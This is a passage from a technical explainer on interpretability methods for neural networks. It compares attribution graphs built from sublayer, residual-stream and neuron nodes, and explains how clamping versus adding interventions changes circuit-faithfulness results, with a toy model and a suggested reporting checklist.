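| Attention | 0.5 | r0→y |
| MLP | 0.4 | r0→p→y |
| Attention, then MLP | 0.2 | r0→p→y |

The arrow r0→y carries 1.5 and p→y carries 0.6, so the arrows into y add up to 2.1. The only arrow into p, r0→p, carries 0.6, which is the value of p. That number is correct here, but r0→p got the same score under the 2024 rule, where it was too high because the attention output had its own node.

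In the real graph, the backward pass that calculates an arrow treats every MLP output as a constant. It passes through attention heads and skip connections but stops at any other feature. Each arrow therefore includes only the paths that don't go through another node, and a feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is exactly the sum of the arrows into it.

The sum still holds when a cross-layer feature writes at several layers. Suppose that, for each unit of its activation, a layer 1 feature adds 0.3 to a later feature's input through its write at layer 1 and 0.2 through its write at layer 2. If the later feature reads the stream just before the MLP in layer 3, the arrow between them carries 0.5 per unit. The write at layer 3 isn't included because it happens after that read. A graph with a residual-stream node after each layer might show the layer 1 feature several times, but here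 it has one node and one arrow to the later feature.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is open-source software that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. One backward pass from a feature gives the arrows into it from every earlier node.

### How well do the graphs match the model?

The addition is exact for the replacement model, in which cross-layer features take the place of the MLPs, but the original model may work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for an 18-layer language model, using 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, small errors at each layer had built up enough to change half of the answers.

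For an attribution graph, the researchers add the errors back in and freeze attention and normalisation, so the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the graph is right, since the error terms would make any set of features match. The researchers therefore changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graph's measure of influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature in the original model. An arrow in one of these graphs is thus a reasonable guess about the original model, but researchers still have to test it there.

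The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues give a clear meaning to the share of an explanation that comes from errors. In a mixed graph, that share can depend on how many nodes carry the same information. Ameisen and colleagues instead take the absolute values of the weights on the arrows into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and trace influence back to where it started. Suppose an output gets 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error, and the feature gets half of its input from a token embedding and half from another error. The embedding then accounts for 0.3 of the output and the errors for 0.7. Inserting exact copies of the feature wouldn't change these shares, because all the influence would still trace back to the same starting points.

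On one example prompt, token embeddings accounted for 61% of the influence with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. Errors accounted for the rest. Because the calculation ignores signs, two influences that cancel each other both count in full, so these figures aren't shares of the output.

### What merging and freezing leave out

On one prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the graph built from single-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. With cross-layer transcoders, these seven features collapsed into features at layer 1. On an example prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

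If the later Copenhagen features are just copies, merging them is right. But some may also contribute to the computation. In the graph with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way too, the shorter graph describes the wrong mechanism.

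An invented example shows how the difference could matter in an experiment. Suppose layer 1 writes 1 unit along some direction, and the MLP in layer 4 reads the amount present and writes the same amount again, for a total of 2. In a replacement model, a cross-layer feature could produce the same total on every normal run by writing 1 unit at layer 1 and another at layer 4. Suppose a researcher then removes the first unit from the stream at layer 2. In the original model, the layer 4 MLP reads 0 and writes 0, so the total is 0. In the replacement model, the feature became active at layer 1 and still writes 1 unit at layer 4, so the total is 1.

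Freezing attention has a different drawback. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding an earlier "Aunt" and attending to the word after it. The attribution graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at option B, but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. They call their graphs essentially useless for prompts like these.

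Training compute is another consideration. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip) with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B. A cross-layer transcoder needs many more decoder weights than separate transcoders with the same number of features, but it needs fewer features to perform equally well, and Ameisen and colleagues judge it at least as good for the same amount of training compute.

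### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the MLP's own neurons as nodes, which requires no additional training. In earlier comparisons, neurons looked like a poor choice because circuits built from them needed far more nodes than circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons used the wrong quantities, the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. They instead use the activations inside the MLP, just before it combines them into an output. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

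With a better method for scoring neurons, about 200 of them were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. The graph needs no error terms, because the MLP's neurons give its output exactly. But the test replaced only the other MLP neurons with their averages and let attention run as usual, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether it helps to exclude paths through other nodes from an arrow's score. They scored the arrows between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in two ways. One score was the total effect of the first neuron on the second. The other was only the direct effect, calculated by treating the MLPs in between as constants. They then kept the strongest arrows under each score and measured how well the resulting circuit worked. The direct scores gave better circuits, which recovered over 80% of the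 model's performance with about 10% of the possible arrows.

This is good evidence that correcting for indirect paths makes a practical difference. It comes from a graph with no residual-stream nodes, so the correction matters even when a graph doesn't contain both a total and its parts. It is needed whenever one node can influence another through a third.

Neuron circuits are still hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as the graph suggested. Altering another group, for the general idea of a state, didn't change the model's top answer.

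### Graphs with only residual-stream features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They drew arrows only from each layer to the next. Each arrow includes everything attention and the MLP do between the two layers, and there is nothing to subtract because no other node lies in between.

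They build a circuit backwards from the answer. They choose the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest arrows to those, and so on back to the start. To keep the graph small, they average each feature over all the patches.

For an image of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for green. A feature for round shapes appears at layer 6, one for round fruits by layer 8, and one for Granny Smith apples at layer 9. The Granny Smith feature then persists to the last layer. The sequence is easy to follow, but the graph doesn't show whether attention gathered the colour and shape from different patches or an MLP combined them at one patch.

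Kim and colleagues tested circuits of many sizes on 1,500 images, setting everything outside the circuit to its median value. They report averages over the different sizes:

| Vision model | Performance recovered by the circuit | Recovered by random features | Drop in later features when earlier ones are removed | Same drop in random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.1% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 35.6% |
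| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

The high recovery figures mainly show that the researchers chose good nodes. The residual stream at a layer carries everything that the later layers use, so a circuit that keeps the right features at each layer can have high recovery even if its arrows are wrong. The last two columns are a better test of the connections. Removing the circuit's features at one layer reduced the activation of its later features by a little over half on average, compared with about a third in random circuits. So the chosen features are more closely connected than random ones, though much of the later features' activation remains.

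The circuits also helped Kim and colleagues edit the model. Photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the circuit for that class included a graffiti feature. They removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading detail rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy barely changed. Removing the graffiti feature didn't require knowing which sublayer had produced it.

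*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses even fewer nodes, with only four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. The method learns an on-off switch for each feature, training the switches to match the original model's output with a penalty for using many features. In one case, fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of the model's performance. The method includes no error terms. The post argues that error terms make bad SAEs look better, because an SAE that reconstructs less leaves more of the vector in a single error node, and the circuit then needs fewer nodes.

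A circuit with no sublayer nodes led the researchers to a flaw in how the model predicts the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary. The circuit depended heavily on features that detect repeated words, which suggested that the model might look for the name anywhere in the dictionary instead of only among the keys. The researchers tested this by making "Ethan" a value instead of a key. Python would have reported an error, but the model gave the start of a number a probability of 66% and the error message 8%.

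The post states that these circuits don't show how or when the model computes something. They also keep the copies that inflate mixed graphs. If the model reads a name at the start and uses it at the end, every SAE in between needs a feature for it, even if no layer changes it. This is why the circuit for the name task became large.

### The case for keeping both kinds

We can compare graph sizes directly for whole components. The table does this for GPT-2 Small, with residual-stream nodes at the end of each layer.

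| Nodes in the graph | Number of nodes | Possible arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayers only | 158 | 32,491 |
| Sublayers and residual stream | 170 | 757 |
| Residual stream only | 14 | 13 |

Adding 12 residual-stream nodes to the sublayer graph removes almost 98% of the possible arrows, because a component then has arrows only within its own layer. This figure includes the input and output, and treats each MLP and each head as a separate node. But an arrow from a head in layer 2 to an MLP in layer 9 shows that that particular head affects that particular MLP. If both connect only to the residual stream, the graph no longer shows which early component affected which late one.

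When the nodes are features, a residual-stream node can recover some of this detail if it represents something that several sublayers produce together. The linear-graph paper traced how GPT-2 Small completes the second "Web" in a text with "M" by copying from an earlier "WebM". At the earlier "M", one MLP feature supplied 35% of the copying feature's activation, and seven more features, from several sublayers, supplied another 33%. They indicated either the letter M or a single capital letter. The sublayer graph has no node for this combined information. If ten features supply it and ten later features use it, the graph needs 100 arrows, but adding a residual-stream feature between them reduces that to 20. This works only if the later features get the information through that residual-stream feature, because any influence that bypasses it needs its own arrow.

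Residual-stream features could also help with attention, the weakest part of the transcoder graphs. How strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 12 earlier dictionaries (the sets of features from one SAE or transcoder) and 50 active features in each, each position has 600 features, which makes 360,000 pairs for a single head. A residual-stream SAE with 50 active features reduces this to 2,500 pairs, plus those that involve its error term. Hanna and colleagues mention that later work adds SAEs for attention outputs or the residual stream to cover what transcoder graphs miss about attention.

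The argument for keeping sublayer nodes is that researchers often want to know where a computation happens. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) applied the method of Marks and colleagues to Gemma 1 2B to study how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Some features detect that the text has just completed an instance of the task, and others later carry the task out. The circuit connects them through attention and MLP sublayers. A graph of the residual stream alone could show that the first group affects the second, but not that attention carries the information between positions, which researchers need to know to decide where to intervene.

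## What happens when both kinds of node are changed in the same run?

Researchers often change several nodes at once to steer a model or to test a whole circuit. If one node is a sublayer output and another is the residual stream it feeds, the result depends on how the researchers make each change.

### Adding and clamping

In the toy model, y is normally 2.1. Adding 1 to the MLP output p raises y to 3.1, and so does adding 1 to r1. A researcher who does both gives the stream a double dose, and y rises to 4.1. Clamping r1 has a different result:

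| Change to p | Change to r1 | p | r1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| None | Add 1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Add 1 | Add 1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Clamp at 1.6 | Add 1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Add 1 | Clamp at 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Add 1 | Clamp at 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If the researcher clamps r1 at 3.1, y is 3.1 whatever they do to p, because a clamp on the downstream node replaces the effect of the upstream change. An addition to the downstream node is instead added to that effect. How the researcher changed p doesn't matter, as long as p ends up at the same value.

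All of these experiments are legitimate, but they measure different effects. The last row shows that p can't affect y without going through r1. The third row shows the effect of two extra units in the stream, so it would be wrong to report the rise of 2 as the effect of adding 1 to p.

The result also depends on which nodes the program recomputes between the change and the output. If a researcher adds 1 to the attention output a and lets the program recompute the MLP, p rises to 1 and y to 3.5. If the researcher holds p at 0.6, y rises only to 3.1.

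Some clamps look like other operations. Suppose a researcher wants to double both p and r1. Doubling p to 1.2 raises r1 to 2.7, and doubling that gives 5.4. But if the program doubles the value of r1 that it saved from the normal run, it gets 4.2. The second version is a clamp, because the change to p no longer affects r1.

The same confusion can arise with features. To set a feature to a target value, a program can add the feature's direction multiplied by the difference between its target and current activations. Suppose an MLP feature and its copy in the residual stream are both off, and the researcher sets both to 5. Setting the MLP feature adds 5 units to the stream, which raises the copy's activation to 5. If the program then recomputes the copy's activation, it adds nothing more. If it uses the copy's saved activation of 0, it adds another 5 units, so the stream receives 10.

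Setting features to zero is safer, because zeroing a feature that is already off does nothing. Marks and colleagues made this kind of edit to a classifier built on Pythia-70M. They had trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies balanced for gender, the classifier's accuracy at profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers matched the person's gender 54% of the time, down from 87.4% (chance is 50%). Removing both a feature and any copy of it among the 55 would have done no harm, as long as the program recomputed each feature before setting it to zero.

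### Testing a circuit that contains both kinds

A circuit test changes far more nodes than a steering experiment. Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average over the data, calculated separately for each token position. The nodes inside the circuit aren't clamped at their normal values. The model recomputes them from whatever reaches them, as Arora and colleagues spell out in their definition of the same test. The score, called faithfulness, is

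faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the average of the output measure. For the empty circuit, every node is at its average value.

To try this on the toy model, suppose r0 averages 0 over the data, so a, p and r1 also average 0. On the current input, r0 is 1. For simplicity, we calculate the score for this input only.

| Nodes in the circuit | r1 | y | Faithfulness |
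|---|---|---|---|
| r0, a, p, r1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 100% |
| r0, p, r1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 67% |
| r0, r1 | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| r0, a, p | 0 (clamped) | 0 | 0% |
| r0, a, p, in a graph without r1 | no node | 2.1 | 100% |

The last two circuits have the same nodes, but only one of their graphs includes r1. In that graph, leaving r1 out of the circuit means clamping it at 0, which removes everything the other three nodes contributed. Nothing blocks those contributions in the graph without r1. A faithfulness score therefore depends on which nodes the graph has and on which of those the circuit keeps.

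In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, a sublayer feature can affect the output only if the circuit also keeps residual-stream nodes that pass its influence on. In Pythia-70M, an MLP feature in layer 2 needs a residual-stream node after each of layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 that responds to the feature or to something computed from it. If the circuit has no such node after one of these layers, the later layers receive only average values instead. Leaving out a sublayer node usually does less damage, because the skip connection still carries the rest of the stream past that sublayer.

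Copies of a feature matter in the test even when they add nothing to the explanation. A researcher who merges a chain of copies into one node must also change the test to let the merged copies respond freely. Otherwise, the test will clamp them at their averages and block the feature they were copying.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes were enough to account for most of the behaviour on this test, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The gap is wider in Gemma-2-2B, where Marks and colleagues report about 500 feature nodes compared with 50,000 neurons.

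Part of this gap may arise because a circuit has to keep a path through every residual-stream layer. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector, including residual-stream vectors. If information about the subject's number is spread over many coordinates, a neuron circuit has to keep enough of them at every layer to preserve that information. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by taking each circuit's nodes from one kind of location. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the test never clamps the stream, and about 200 neurons were enough in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. But using activations inside the MLP instead of its output coordinates also made their circuits much smaller, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from clamping the stream.

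Li and Subramani build one set of circuits from residual-stream features only, using one SAE after each of a Gemma model's 26 layers (425,984 features in total). A residual-stream clamp therefore has no sublayer nodes to override, but influence still has to pass through kept nodes at all 26 layers. They choose the nodes by comparing each feature's activation on two inputs. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example have different activations on the two inputs and so get a nonzero score.

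A feature that is equally active on both inputs therefore scores zero, even if later layers depend on it. Whether this matters in the test depends on the value given to omitted nodes. Setting the feature to its average changes little if its activation is almost the same on every sentence. Setting it to zero removes a signal that later layers always receive, and Arora and colleagues warn that zeros may push the model outside its normal range.

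Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's nodes to their averages. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term in place. With neurons, this took hundreds of removals in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This is good evidence that the chosen features matter, but it doesn't show that only a few sublayer features matter, because setting one residual-stream feature to its average blocks all the sublayer features that act through it.

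### What the error terms carry

An error term is a single node in the circuit, but it can carry a whole vector of information. Marks and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare circuits containing error terms with neuron circuits, and they repeated the test without error terms. Leaving out the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited its performance no matter how many features the circuit kept. Leaving out only the attention and MLP errors was less disruptive.

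The SAEs used in the Gemma circuits differ by location in the same way as those for Pythia-70M. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss more than replacing an attention or MLP output did. Setting the residual stream to its average also does far more damage than doing the same to one sublayer's output, because that output is usually a small fraction of the stream.

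In a mixed circuit, errors at successive residual-stream layers can also compound. Suppose an MLP feature changes the stream, and at each layer the kept features capture 90% of the change that reaches them. If the test clamps the errors and other features at their averages, 66% of the change remains after four layers and 6% after 26. These figures overstate the loss if successive SAEs miss the same part of the change, because that part can only be lost once. An error in the MLP's own SAE removes part of the change at only one location.

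A small error can also grow as later layers process it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports that replacing the stream with its reconstruction generally changes the model's output less at later layers than at earlier ones. This might be because the early SAEs lose something important, or because the many layers after them amplify small errors. To distinguish these explanations, the paper compares the original vector with its reconstruction as both pass through the same later layers, measuring how far apart they are after each layer. If the gap starts small and grows, amplification is the more likely explanation.

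We can't tell from either result what information the error terms contain. A researcher could test this by clamping the errors at their averages and a later residual-stream feature at its normal value in the same run. If the behaviour returns, most of the damage went through that feature, so the errors probably contained something that the model uses to compute it. This test is informative only if the researcher restores just a few features, because restoring the whole stream at a later layer, at every position, would bring the behaviour back whatever the errors contained, just as clamping r1 at 2.1 gives y = 2.1 whatever happens upstream.

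### Features that write to several layers

A change can apply the same effect twice even when the graph has no residual-stream nodes. The cross-layer features of Ameisen and colleagues write to the MLP outputs of several layers, so a researcher who changes one has to decide where to apply the change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the obvious method of adding the feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs, because what the feature writes at one layer may, in the original model, cause what it writes at the next.

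In the earlier example, the MLP in layer 1 writes 1 unit and the MLP in layer 4 writes an amount equal to what it reads. Suppose a researcher wants to double the cross-layer feature that represents both writes.

| Method | MLP 1 writes | MLP 4 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add the feature's contribution at both layers during the run | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Calculate both outputs in advance and clamp them | 2 | 2 | 4 |
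| Clamp layer 1 and let layer 4 respond | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the feature should double the total to 4. The first method gives 5 because the MLP in layer 4 already writes 2 units in response to the change in layer 1, and the researcher then adds one more.

In a procedure they call constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range once from the normal run, and clamp the outputs at those values. The layers after the range respond as usual, except that the researchers keep the attention patterns from the normal run.

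The clamps also block real effects inside the range. If the range is layers 1 to 5, a change to a layer 1 feature can alter the input to a layer 3 feature. But the MLP outputs at layers 3 to 5 are fixed, so that feature's response doesn't change them. If the range covered every layer, nothing in the MLPs could respond, and the experiment wouldn't test how the model reacts.

The choice of end layer can therefore change the size of the result. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features at layer 13 and later that promote parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 as they extended the range, then shrink as the clamps covered more of the acronym features.

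Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so it captures the knock-on effects of the change, at least as the replacement model represents them. But it has to convert vectors into features and back repeatedly, and the errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking arrows because it changes less at once.

Even so, constrained patching can make some arrows look better tested than they are. With attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is close to arithmetic. If the patching range ends at the layer where the second feature reads the stream, the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the arrow. In the example above, clamping both MLPs gives 4 by construction, whereas clamping only the first tests whether the fourth layer responds as predicted from the feature. For a chain in which feature A activates B and B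 activates C, the useful test is to suppress A and measure the change in C and the output.

The researchers found such chains in an addition problem, 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the features for the last digit of the sum and left those for its approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning, with 6 added to 6, would predict 92. The experiment supports separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size more strongly than it supports an exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

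The strength of the change also matters. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a feature to the opposite of its normal value, so a feature at 3 goes to −3, which is twice as large a change as removing it. At this strength, suppressing a feature that promotes any single letter followed by A (as in "DA") hardly affected the acronym, but setting the feature to −5 times its normal value did affect it. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism and have to be exaggerated to compensate. That is plausible, but we can't infer from an effect at −5 times the normal value how much the feature contributes at its normal strength.

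### What a paper should report

Software such as the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues lets researchers set transcoder features to any value they like, so the name of the tool doesn't tell a reader what they did. For an experiment that changes both a total and its parts, a paper should state:

- **The changes.** For each node, the layer, the token positions, and either the value it was clamped at or the amount added. If the amount depends on the node's current activation, the paper should say whether that activation comes from the normal run or from the run with the earlier changes.
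- **What could respond.** Which later nodes the model recomputed and which the researchers held fixed, including error terms, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
- **The values of omitted nodes.** Whether the test used zeros or averages, which texts the averages came from, and whether each token position had its own. The paper should also list the nodes in the full graph, since the test clamps nodes that never appear in the circuit.
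- **The range of layers and the strength.** Ameisen and colleagues choose the end layer that suppresses the output most for each group of features. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can matter, but it favours large effects. Showing the results for every end layer would let readers see how much depends on the choice.
- **The separate results.** The effect of each change alone, next to the effect of making them together.

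Comparing the joint effect with the effect of each change alone can show that an increase was applied twice, even when the description leaves this unclear. In the toy model, adding 1 to p or to r1 alone raises y by 1. Making both changes raises y by 2 if they add together, or by 1 if the second clamps r1 to its original value plus 1. The description "We increased both nodes by 1" fits either result, while "We added 1 to p, recomputed r1, and added 1 to the new value" fits only the increase of 2.
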